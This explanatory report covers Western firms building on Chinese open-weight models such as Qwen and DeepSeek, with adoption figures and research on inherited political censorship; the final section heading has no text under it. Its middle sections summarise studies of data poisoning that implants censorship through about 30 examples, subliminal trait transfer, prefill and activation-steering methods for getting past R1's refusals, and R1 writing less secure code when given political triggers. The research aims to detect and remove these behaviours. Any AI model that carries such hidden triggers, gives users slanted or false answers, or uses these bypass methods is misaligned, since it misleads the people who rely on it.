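# Western Open-Source Developers' Views on Building on Censored Chinese AI Models

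## What does it mean to build on a Chinese base model, and who does it?

Several Chinese companies publish AI language models that anyone may download, run and alter for free. The two most prominent are Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes Qwen, and DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model became famous in January 2025. Companies and researchers in the United States and Europe now use these models as the starting point for chatbots, coding assistants, legal software and experiments. Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, calls them "unavoidable" in the global competition over AI.

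Many of the same models refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeat the Chinese government's position when a user asks about Taiwan. Western developers have argued since late 2024 about how much this matters. A product that sorts support tickets may never receive a political question, but its developer has no easy way to find out what else the model learned. A good deal of Western software is now built on models of this kind.

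### What a developer downloads

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. If a company publishes the weights, as Qwen's and DeepSeek's developers do, the model is open-weight. Outsiders can run and change it, but they usually cannot see what it learned from because the company keeps the training data private. A fully open model, such as the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also comes with its training data and code. Journalists and executives tend to call both kinds "open source".

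Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. The result, called a pretrained-only checkpoint, contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't consistently answer questions. In post-training, the company shows the model example conversations, scores its attempts at new ones, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline certain questions, and the technique is the same whether the question is about nerve gas or Tiananmen Square. Pretraining can also add a slant if the documents favor one view or if the company has removed some of them.

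In this report, a base model is whatever model a developer starts from, often one that has already finished post-training. Research papers tend to use the term only for a model that has been pretrained and nothing more. Developers adapt a base model into a derivative model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as an airline's old support conversations.

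Distillation makes a model's origins harder to trace. A developer trains a student model on answers written by a teacher model, without copying the teacher's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers written by R1 to fine-tune several smaller models from Alibaba and the American company Meta. One was a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights, which originated in California but got its manner of answering partly from DeepSeek in Hangzhou. It had been downloaded 4.6 million times by May 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*, a statistical survey of open models (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

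### The data stays, the behaviour comes along

Text typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to DeepSeek's servers in China. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. The weights are a file of numbers that the company's software uses to compute answers, and they cannot send data anywhere. However, some models come with extra program code, which needs the same scrutiny as any other code from the internet. A model that the company has allowed to browse the web or run programs can also send data out through those tools.

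A Chinese developer can censor a model at two points. It can put a filter around its online service to block questions or delete answers, but that filter stays on the developer's servers when someone downloads the model. It can also teach the model to refuse during post-training, and that refusal is stored in the weights, so it comes with the download. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it pushes them towards whatever the new examples reward, and a thousand customer-service conversations about lost luggage don't reward a frank answer about Tiananmen. The extra training might still remove the refusal by accident, or leave it intact. Researchers have had to test which happens, because nobody can deduce it from first principles.

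### Where the censorship comes from

In July 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "socialist core values", and their services must not produce content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity. The article also prohibits more familiar categories of content, such as obscenity and ethnic hatred.

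The Measures do not specify how to check compliance. China's information security standards committee set out tests in a February 2024 technical document, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn for a test. The provider must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5 percent of those tested.

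Without the 5 percent ceiling, a company could pass by having its model refuse anything that mentions China. But the model must answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, and a separate test requires at least 90 percent of its answers in general to be acceptable. A model that passes has therefore learned to decline some questions and give approved answers to closely related ones. A foreign developer will notice a refusal at once, but can much more easily miss that an answer is an approved one, because it is fluent and on topic.

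Both documents concern services for the public inside China. A company in Ohio that runs Qwen for American customers has no duties under them, and the Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Neither document plainly obliges Alibaba to censor a file that it publishes for foreigners to download. Alibaba and DeepSeek probably release censored models abroad because they also serve users at home, and training a second, uncensored version for export would be expensive and risk political trouble.

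### How many developers build on these models

Most developers publish and download open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website run by an American company of the same name, and most adoption figures come from its records. Of these figures, the number of new derivative models bears most directly on building. Developers who upload an adapted model can tag the model it came from, and Lambert and Brand counted those tags month by month. They included only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies that were merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

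By this count, Qwen was the base for 1 percent of new derivatives in January 2024. Its share stayed at 40 percent or more from May 2025 and reached 69 percent in February 2026. Llama, the earlier favourite, fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent. All Chinese developers together accounted for 70 percent in February 2026, so among public derivatives "a Chinese base model" nearly always means Qwen. Spam that got through the filter distorted the June 2024 figures, and the count omits adapted models that companies keep private.

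Running totals are a rougher measure. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. The number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news portal's summary of the autumn edition. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were over 300,000, which matches none of Hugging Face's counts and may include models on other sites.

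Politicians and journalists quote download figures most often. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. The Decoder cites a separate study of popular new models in 2025 that put China's share at 44.2 percent and the United States' at 27.9 percent.

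Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if nobody uses the model. A bank that fetches a model once, copies it to a thousand servers and answers millions of customers adds only one. Overcounting inflates the totals for small models, which are quick to fetch, and Alibaba publishes many of them. In February 2026, six small Qwen models drew about as many downloads as the entire catalogues of six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Totals also differ by source. Alibaba told Fortune that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, but at the rate Lambert and Brand measured for February 2026, 153.6 million a month, six months would total less than one billion.

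Traffic is a better guide where it is public. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, counts the text that each model processes. Among its ten busiest open models, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. The companies rank differently by traffic, however, with DeepSeek first at 31.1 percent and the phone maker Xiaomi second at 27.2. This is because customers of such services want large models that they could not easily run themselves, while people who fine-tune want small ones. Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures show the same trend, which is true of the rise of Chinese models.

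### Three companies

A firm that fine-tunes Qwen for its own use has no reason to upload the result, so public counts are weak evidence about commercial products. The US Congress has produced better evidence. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint inquiry, and in November they published what three companies had told them. The two Republican chairmen regard the use of Chinese models as a danger to the country, but the figures come mostly from the companies' own documents and briefings.

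Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap", as The Wire China (2025) reported. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The lawmakers accept that hosting the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba and has paid it nothing for the models, so the arrangement would not have appeared in purchase records.

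Anysphere makes Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. It built Composer 2, its own model sold inside Cursor, on a Kimi model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that the public found out only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, programmers who paid for Composer 2 had no particular reason to check whether it refused to discuss topics that are politically sensitive in China. Cursor has since said that Kimi provided the foundation, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The committees worry more generally that developers can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products, which keep the original's training and behaviour without its label.

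Such models can spread widely inside one firm, as they have at the food-delivery company DoorDash. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) defines this as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each family. That is a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, and some of the 25 may be little more than long experiments. DoorDash also told the committees that replacing a model could take up to six months. Headlines have emphasized that estimate, but it applies to one model embedded in a larger system, and the company said it could move most of its other uses almost at once.

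Other firms have announced similar choices without being subpoenaed. Thomson Reuters, the information company, said in August 2026 that it had built an in-house model for document review on an adapted Qwen, for work it previously gave to Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and whose backers include OpenAI, post-trained its new model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both examples come from Fortune (2026). Most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were also Chinese models that somebody had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or fitted to particular chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report.

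### Why they choose them

The committees' explanation is that the models are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". Fortune reported that in July 2026 a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $4.40, and Kimi K3 cost $15. A firm that runs the weights itself pays for computers instead of tokens, so these prices are only a rough guide to what Airbnb saves. Coinbase's chief executive says the cryptocurrency exchange halved its AI spending partly by moving staff to Kimi and GLM.

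The best open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, according to a Hugging Face comparison cited by 凤凰网. That delay is acceptable for many jobs. DoorDash's technology chief told Fortune that the company gives Kimi its "lower-level work". Bot Mutiny reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. So a company may decide to hold the weights itself for reasons unrelated to China, and then find that the strongest candidates are Chinese.

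A developer who holds the weights can train the model on private data, run it anywhere and keep the same version for years, whereas the seller of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, argued that a strong open model that has been deeply specialised can do the work at lower cost than an ever larger general one. More than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences, which allow companies to modify the models and sell what they build, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, another Chinese summary of Hugging Face's data.

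Some newer licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for later versions, but it may have to look elsewhere for a successor.

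## Does the political censorship survive when a Western developer adapts the model?

Some of the censorship often survives. How much depends mainly on which version of the model the developer starts from and what the new training examples contain. The language of the prompt also matters, because some Chinese models that answer frankly in English refuse or recite the official position in Chinese.

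### The models before anyone adapts them

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by Pan and Xu, tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the country of origin made a bigger difference than the language. Some answers were false, and one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

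In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in the downloadable copy of DeepSeek's R1, so the censorship is in that copy's weights and not just in a server's filter. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. The collection can't show how often R1 censors prompts, because they kept only those it censored. To measure this, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

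In 97 percent of the 10,030 censored cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first and gave a stock patriotic answer, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It rarely refused to answer. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 1,344 of the same prompts, or 13 percent, so a developer can't assume that two models from one company behave alike.

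*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared answers in English and Chinese. GLM-Z1, from the company now called Z.ai, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but refused in Chinese on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Frank also compared three generations of Qwen. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 4 of 16 Chinese prompts. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but they scored 5 out of 5 for slanting their answers towards the party's account. A single AI judge gave those scores, and Frank found that AI judges classify answers as politically evasive two to three times as often as human readers do, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a developer who counts only refusals would wrongly conclude that the newer Qwen models are uncensored.

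The pattern continues in more recent models. In July 2026, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues) asked models to write social media posts making 50 uncontroversial claims and 50 well-documented claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the uncontroversial requests and 18 percent of the China-critical ones. For V4 Pro the figures were 96 and 41 percent. For GLM 5.2 they were 99 and 92 percent, a smaller gap than for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The researchers reached every model through OpenRouter, so they could not separate what a model had learned from what a provider's filter blocked. Moonshot's filter, for example, stopped 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3.

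### Where in training it enters

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that censored facts are mostly suppressed in Qwen3 models rather than missing. The models usually gave false answers about Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, but occasionally gave correct ones to the same questions. They answered correctly more often when the researchers had them continue plain text instead of using the conversation format. Models learn the conversation format in post-training, which strongly suggests that much of the suppression comes from there too.

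Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, examined what instruction training changed in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the pretrained-only checkpoint until its internal activity on ordinary prompts matched that of the instruction-trained version. Then they gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts and measured the mismatch in internal activity for each group. The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics showed the largest mismatch, which suggests that instruction training changed how Qwen handles those topics specifically, beyond any general changes. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no comparable mismatch on those topics.

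That suggests post-training introduced something specific to these topics in Qwen2.5. The experiment compared internal activity but didn't examine the answers, so developers can't use it to predict how a product will respond. It also can't show that Alibaba added the behaviour on purpose. The signal was much weaker in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and all the models tested were small.

A developer who starts from the pretrained-only Qwen therefore probably avoids much of the censorship, but has to do all the post-training. The pretraining text may still have biased the model. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for what a model learns from text that has already been censored. Chinese standards make some of this bias likely, since they keep blocked sources out of the training data. *Exporting Ideologies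 via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) notes that even Wikipedia is excluded. Better post-training can't bring out facts that were missing from the model's training data.

Starting from the instruction-trained version is easier, but it brings the censorship along unless the new training dislodges it.

### Four Japanese derivatives of Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi tested what happens in practice. Japanese companies have released many models built on Qwen, partly because it handles Japanese well. The study put 300 questions to each of 25 models, among them four Qwen derivatives from three Japanese companies. A program then searched the answers for phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot answer", and of hedging, such as "as an AI language model". The percentages in the study convert to these counts:

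| Models | Number tested | Answers | Refused or hedged | Share | Range between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 5,100 | about 2,075 | 40.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 1,200 | about 140 | 11.7% | 0 to 35.7% |
| Western (Llama) | 4 | 1,200 | about 69 | 5.8% | 0 to 21.3% |

None of the four derivatives matched the averages, which suggest that adaptation removes most of the censorship and leaves a little behind. Two never refused or hedged, one did so 33 times, and the other did so 107 times. That last model's rate was 35.7 percent, higher than the 29.7 percent of the mildest original Qwen model in the test. The Western average is just as misleading, because Llama 2 13B alone produced about 64 of the 69 cases.

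All four derivatives were further pretrained on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why two showed no censorship. Ito and Takaguchi could not identify the cause. They also withheld the models' names, so nobody can compare each derivative with its parent model, the natural way to measure how much censorship survived.

The scoring misses slanted answers. Asked about Taiwan, one derivative replied that the island is "an inseparable part of China" and that the Chinese government opposes separatism. In translation, that reply contains none of the phrases on the list, so the program would presumably have counted it as an ordinary answer. Answers were also limited to 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, which would have cut off anything that came later. The true rate of inherited censorship could therefore be higher than 11.7 percent.

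Other features of the test have the opposite effect. All the questions were in Chinese, but these companies' customers write in Japanese, and most Western users write in English. Many questions also asked for help with something dubious, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence. A model can refuse such requests without any Chinese censorship, as Llama 2 did. Naseh and colleagues found the same problem in an older collection of China-related prompts, about 83 percent of which OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused.

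The study covered only four derivatives, too few to estimate what share of adapted models keep the censorship. But it shows that ordinary commercial retraining sometimes leaves much of the censorship in place and sometimes leaves none that a keyword search can find. A company that has adapted Qwen therefore has to test its own model to learn how much remains.

### What passes through distillation

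In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, reported using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to train models from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, in financial reasoning. It then tested whether the trained models had picked up DeepSeek's political censorship. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on the forum Hacker News under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

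The test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one about somewhere else. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by 45.45 points between the Chinese question and its counterpart. Every student stayed within one point of the model it had started as. CTGT ran V4 Flash on its own machines because OpenRouter had blocked some of the questions, so at least part of that model's censorship is in the downloaded model itself.

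Several readers of the post thought the result obvious, because the training examples were about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. cgorlla replied, fairly, that companies usually distil for a narrow purpose like this. The result is useful for a bank that wants a better financial model, but it is little evidence about a general chatbot whose teacher also supplied the answers about history. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that CTGT tested one pair of models and did not establish why nothing carried over. The article's headline goes too far, because GPT-OSS had no Chinese censorship to undo.

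DeepSeek's own six distilled models, which it trained on about 800,000 examples, show a similar pattern, at least in English. Naseh and colleagues tested each model on 10,030 prompts, and each censored only 15 to 30 prompts, mostly about Tiananmen. Casademunt and colleagues left the largest Llama-based model out of their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

When Frank tested a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Qwen, human readers found party-line framing in 78 percent of its 32 Chinese answers. In English, the same model had censored 0.29 percent of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock replies while Frank's readers looked for slant. The underlying Qwen model may account for much of the rest. An ordinary Qwen2.5 of the same size gave party-line framing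 in 94 percent of its Chinese answers, so the distilled model's framing could have come from its starting weights rather than from R1.

Distillation can transfer censorship if the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed. With only ten censored examples, the rate was 82 percent. The censorship also spread to sensitive Chinese topics that the examples had not mentioned. A developer who trains on a Chinese model's answers would therefore do well to search them for political material first, since censored answers made up only about 3 percent of the training data in this experiment.

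Searching the data may not be enough if teacher and student are closely related. Researchers have found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated material, an effect they call subliminal learning. In the best-known experiment, a model trained to like owls generated only number sequences, and students trained on those numbers came to like owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same family. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that students distilled from altered versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 picked up undesirable behaviour even though the training examples were all harmless. The tests covered responses to harmful requests, so whether political censorship transfers this way remains an open question.

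CTGT's teacher and student had unrelated starting weights, which could explain its result just as well as the financial examples do. CTGT plans a follow-up with a Chinese teacher and a Qwen student, which should help separate these explanations. But the follow-up would not test the most common case, in which a company fine-tunes Qwen directly and so starts with the censored weights.

### Removing it on purpose

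Some developers have tried to train the censorship out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and used these to retrain R1 into a model it called R1 1776. Microsoft released its own retrained R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025.

Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 of their English prompts, and it showed none of the forms of censorship that they had defined. They then tried a simpler method on the original R1, starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". R1 usually answered once it had started to reason, and the method worked on about 98 percent of the prompts. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the original R1's answers under this method as more accurate in 58 percent of cases and R1 1776's in 42 percent. R1 1776 had, for instance, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin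 as a student leader in the 1989 protests. An AI judge's ratings are rough evidence, but the original R1 clearly contained a good deal of information that its censored answers left out, and retraining a model to remove censorship doesn't ensure that its answers are accurate.

Training that doesn't target the censorship can also reduce it. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, and its answers about censored subjects became more truthful. This may partly explain why some derivatives lose the censorship without anyone trying to remove it. However, none of the methods in the study eliminated all the false answers.

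A more precise approach is to find the pattern of internal activity that marks a question as politically sensitive and subtract it while the model runs. Frank did this to four models. In three of them, the share of accurate answers rose only slightly, from 47 to 53 percent. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but named the wrong event in 39 percent of its answers, in one case Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. A developer who checked only for refusals would have thought the method had worked.

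### Sensitive words and insecure code

Most of these companies don't sell products for discussing politics, so a finding about code may worry them more. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, from the security company CrowdStrike, tested R1 on programming tasks with irrelevant details added, such as who the software was for. R1 wrote significantly less secure code when those details mentioned Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet.

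The experiment combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding text and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code about 19 percent of the time under neutral conditions, and 27.2 percent when it was told that it was working on an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about eight percentage points as almost 50 percent over the baseline. If each version covered every task five times, the Tibet version produced 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the neutral rate.

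The extra flaws seem more likely to be an accidental side effect of the censorship training than sabotage, since a saboteur would presumably want something more dependable than 20 extra flawed programs in 250. R1 tends to skip its reasoning when a prompt mentions a forbidden subject, and code written without that step could well be worse. Naseh and colleagues saw something similar in their Taiwan experiment, where the added censorship made the student model skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions too. Nobody has shown that skipped reasoning causes the flaws in the coding tests.

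With 121 versions of a prompt, a few odd results could also arise by chance, but it is suspicious that the words with the clearest effect are all ones that Chinese censors watch for. Or any emotive detail might distract the model. Testing that would require comparable words with no connection to China, such as the names of persecuted groups elsewhere.

CrowdStrike's figures are for R1 itself, and a fine-tuned derivative might do better or worse. A company that writes software with a derivative can check by running its own coding tasks with and without the sensitive words and comparing the flaws in the code.

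## What do Nathan Lambert and the ATOM Project argue?

A company can test its own version of Qwen for censorship, but it will only find the problems it thinks to look for. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, argues that doubt about undetected problems will remain as long as the training data is private, and that the United States should build its own open models. He also opposes banning Chinese models.

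Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and compiled *The ATOM Report* with Florian Brand. He worked at Hugging Face and later at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where he was a post-training lead and helped build the Olmo models. Olmo competes with Qwen for researchers' attention, so Lambert stood to gain when people distrusted Chinese models. He acknowledged this in 2025, recommending Olmo with the words "of course, I'm biased".

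### Why some companies refused free models

In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Interconnects, May 2025), Lambert wrote that far more Western companies were refusing to use Qwen and DeepSeek than people realised. Some would not run the models even on their own servers, although their engineers knew that weights cannot send anything back to China. Lambert had worked at companies that avoided Chinese online services because they could not complete the legal and compliance checks, but he was still shocked to hear that firms were turning down the weights too.

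These companies feared that the models might slowly bring Chinese values into their systems, or write code with a hidden weakness that an attacker could use. Models were also starting to run commands on company machines, where a bad output can do damage at once. Lambert had once sympathised with a social-media user who compared avoiding Chinese models to refusing to use a pen because it was made in China. He came to think the comparison missed something, because nobody can measure everything a language model might write.

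Lambert knew of no evidence of Chinese tampering and thought the current models were very likely safe. But Alibaba and DeepSeek can't fully convince a customer of that without releasing their training data, and many people expected the risk to grow as AI became more important in geopolitics. He concluded that a large IT department could therefore reasonably refuse to take that risk.

The same reasoning counts against most American models, whose makers also keep their training data private. It also overstates how much having the data would help. In an experiment by Naseh and colleagues, thirty censored answers about Taiwan were enough to change a model, and so few would be hard to find in an enormous collection. Still, anyone who has the data can search it for "Taiwan", which nobody outside Alibaba can do with Qwen's.

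Lambert thought the common view of the censorship was too simple. He cited SpeechMap, a public project that tests which political prompts models will answer. Chinese models evaded many of its questions about China, but he judged them more permissive in general use than many American models. Microsoft retrained R1 to make it less censored, but its version refused outright more often than any other model based on DeepSeek V3. He asked how many Western companies would care about answers on Chinese topics. A firm that sorts support tickets probably wouldn't, although CrowdStrike's later finding about insecure code suggests that the censorship may also affect programming work.

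The claim about adoption is the weakest part of the post. Lambert admitted that readers would have to trust his "hearsay", because companies rarely announce that they have decided against something. Airbnb, DoorDash and Thomson Reuters have since turned out to use Chinese models, so either the reluctance was never general or it faded. But the claim still makes sense for banks and other regulated businesses, which must put suppliers through the kind of compliance review Lambert described. Lambert (2026) reported in *Podcast #21* that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers worried about long-term dependence on China. Amazon now offers a competing model, so its chief executive is not a neutral source.

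### From an "American DeepSeek" to ATOM

On 4 July 2025, Lambert proposed a plan in response to the complaint in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*. He wanted a fully open model within two years that matched the scale and performance of the best publicly available models of 2025, released with its training logs and an account of the decisions behind it. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. The model would help make Western tools the default for AI research again and give companies an alternative to closed models from a few profit-making firms.

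He also explained why it would not be enough to retrain a Chinese model, as Perplexity did with R1 to try to remove its censorship. He gave three reasons, none of them about censorship. First, nobody could ever prove that such a model would not leave vulnerabilities in code, though he thought it very unlikely to do so in the near future. Second, Chinese companies would engage less fully with the American legal system on matters such as copyright. Third, he predicted that their models would shift over time towards supporting software that competes with America's strongest companies.

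A month later, Lambert relaunched the idea as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Its memo, reprinted in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, calls for at least one American lab, and preferably several, to train open models on 10,000 or more leading AI chips. By his count, China already had at least five labs whose open models matched or beat the best American open model. He wanted results within 6 to 12 months. Supporters could endorse the memo by signing it on the project's website, without committing any money. Lambert called ATOM a community movement and said he was not raising money or starting an organisation.

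The memo gives no total budget. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them cost about $175 million a year. At that price, the July estimate could cover one laboratory for two years, excluding salaries, but not several.

Most of the memo is about research. Google published the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and Lambert argues that the next such breakthrough will probably come from wherever researchers share their models and methods. In 2025 one of the most popular lines of research was training models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises. Researchers did most of this work on Qwen, but they could not see what it had already learned, which made it harder to tell how much their own training had added.

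In a memo of more than 2,000 words, Lambert mentions backdoors and insecure code in one sentence, as a reason why some sectors had been slow to adopt Chinese models. Another sentence covers the worry that the models' outputs are censored or at odds with American values. Much of the rest is about market share and the declining performance of American open models.

Lambert (2026) kept to those priorities in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October. He gave four reasons for building open language models, including safety and America's weakening position in AI science. Censorship was not among them, and most of his case would hold even if Chinese models like Qwen were uncensored.

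### Who would pay, and who would use the models?

Lambert soon found it harder to see where the money would come from. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* (March 2026), he said that he would probably have to befriend a billionaire or spend years assembling a consortium of companies that could not afford to train a model alone. Ball, a writer on AI policy, suggested that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could also contribute, but disliked the likely result, which he called "a socialist outcome".

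Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that by July, Ball was working for OpenAI and warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Lambert partly agrees. He had told Ball that AI could not be economically sustainable if every model were open, and he wants strong open models to exist alongside closed ones.

Money alone may not be enough to strengthen American open models. In November 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that they lack talent because the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are scattered across a hundred start-ups. Lambert agreed completely in *Interconnects*. He had written in the ATOM memo that America already had the talent, computing power and capital, and just needed to get them to the right place. But persuading researchers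 to leave Anthropic for an open laboratory is much harder for a donor than buying the laboratory chips.

The project's nationalism is open to criticism too. Lambert ended the memo with a warning about "AI supremacy", and in an August 2025 interview for NonZero Newsletter, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether the rivalry over open models is really zero-sum. The question is awkward for ATOM because Chinese labs could also download a fully open American model and learn how to build it. Still, the plan is less nationalist than the project's name suggests. In the July 2025 post, Lambert praised his Chinese colleagues and directed his distrust at the Chinese government's ties to AI companies. He also wanted open models as a check on powerful American firms.

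It was also uncertain whether developers would use American open models, but some have done well. OpenAI released GPT-OSS the day after the ATOM memo appeared, and Lambert told Ball that after a "horrible launch" it had become one of the most popular models ever. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 discussion with Brand, Lambert said Google's Gemma models were matching Qwen's in adoption. Researchers may be slower to switch. He expects the change to take several generations of Gemma, because researchers have designed so many experiments around small Qwen models and know them so well.

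Few people expected the strongest American candidate to come from Amazon, which shut its advanced AI laboratory in July 2026 and then released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. Lambert estimated that Ergo was six months behind the best closed models. American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind, and Chinese ones four to six. However, Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence, and Brand complained that this creates legal work for customers with little benefit to Amazon.

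American politicians now want much the same thing as Lambert. On 1 September 2026 a House subcommittee passed a bill directing the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*). Two weeks later the Treasury Secretary gave Congress a similar message (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). But the memo's deadline had passed by then, and in October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* still described Chinese labs as "the global default" for open-weight AI.

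### Olmo 3 and the visit to China

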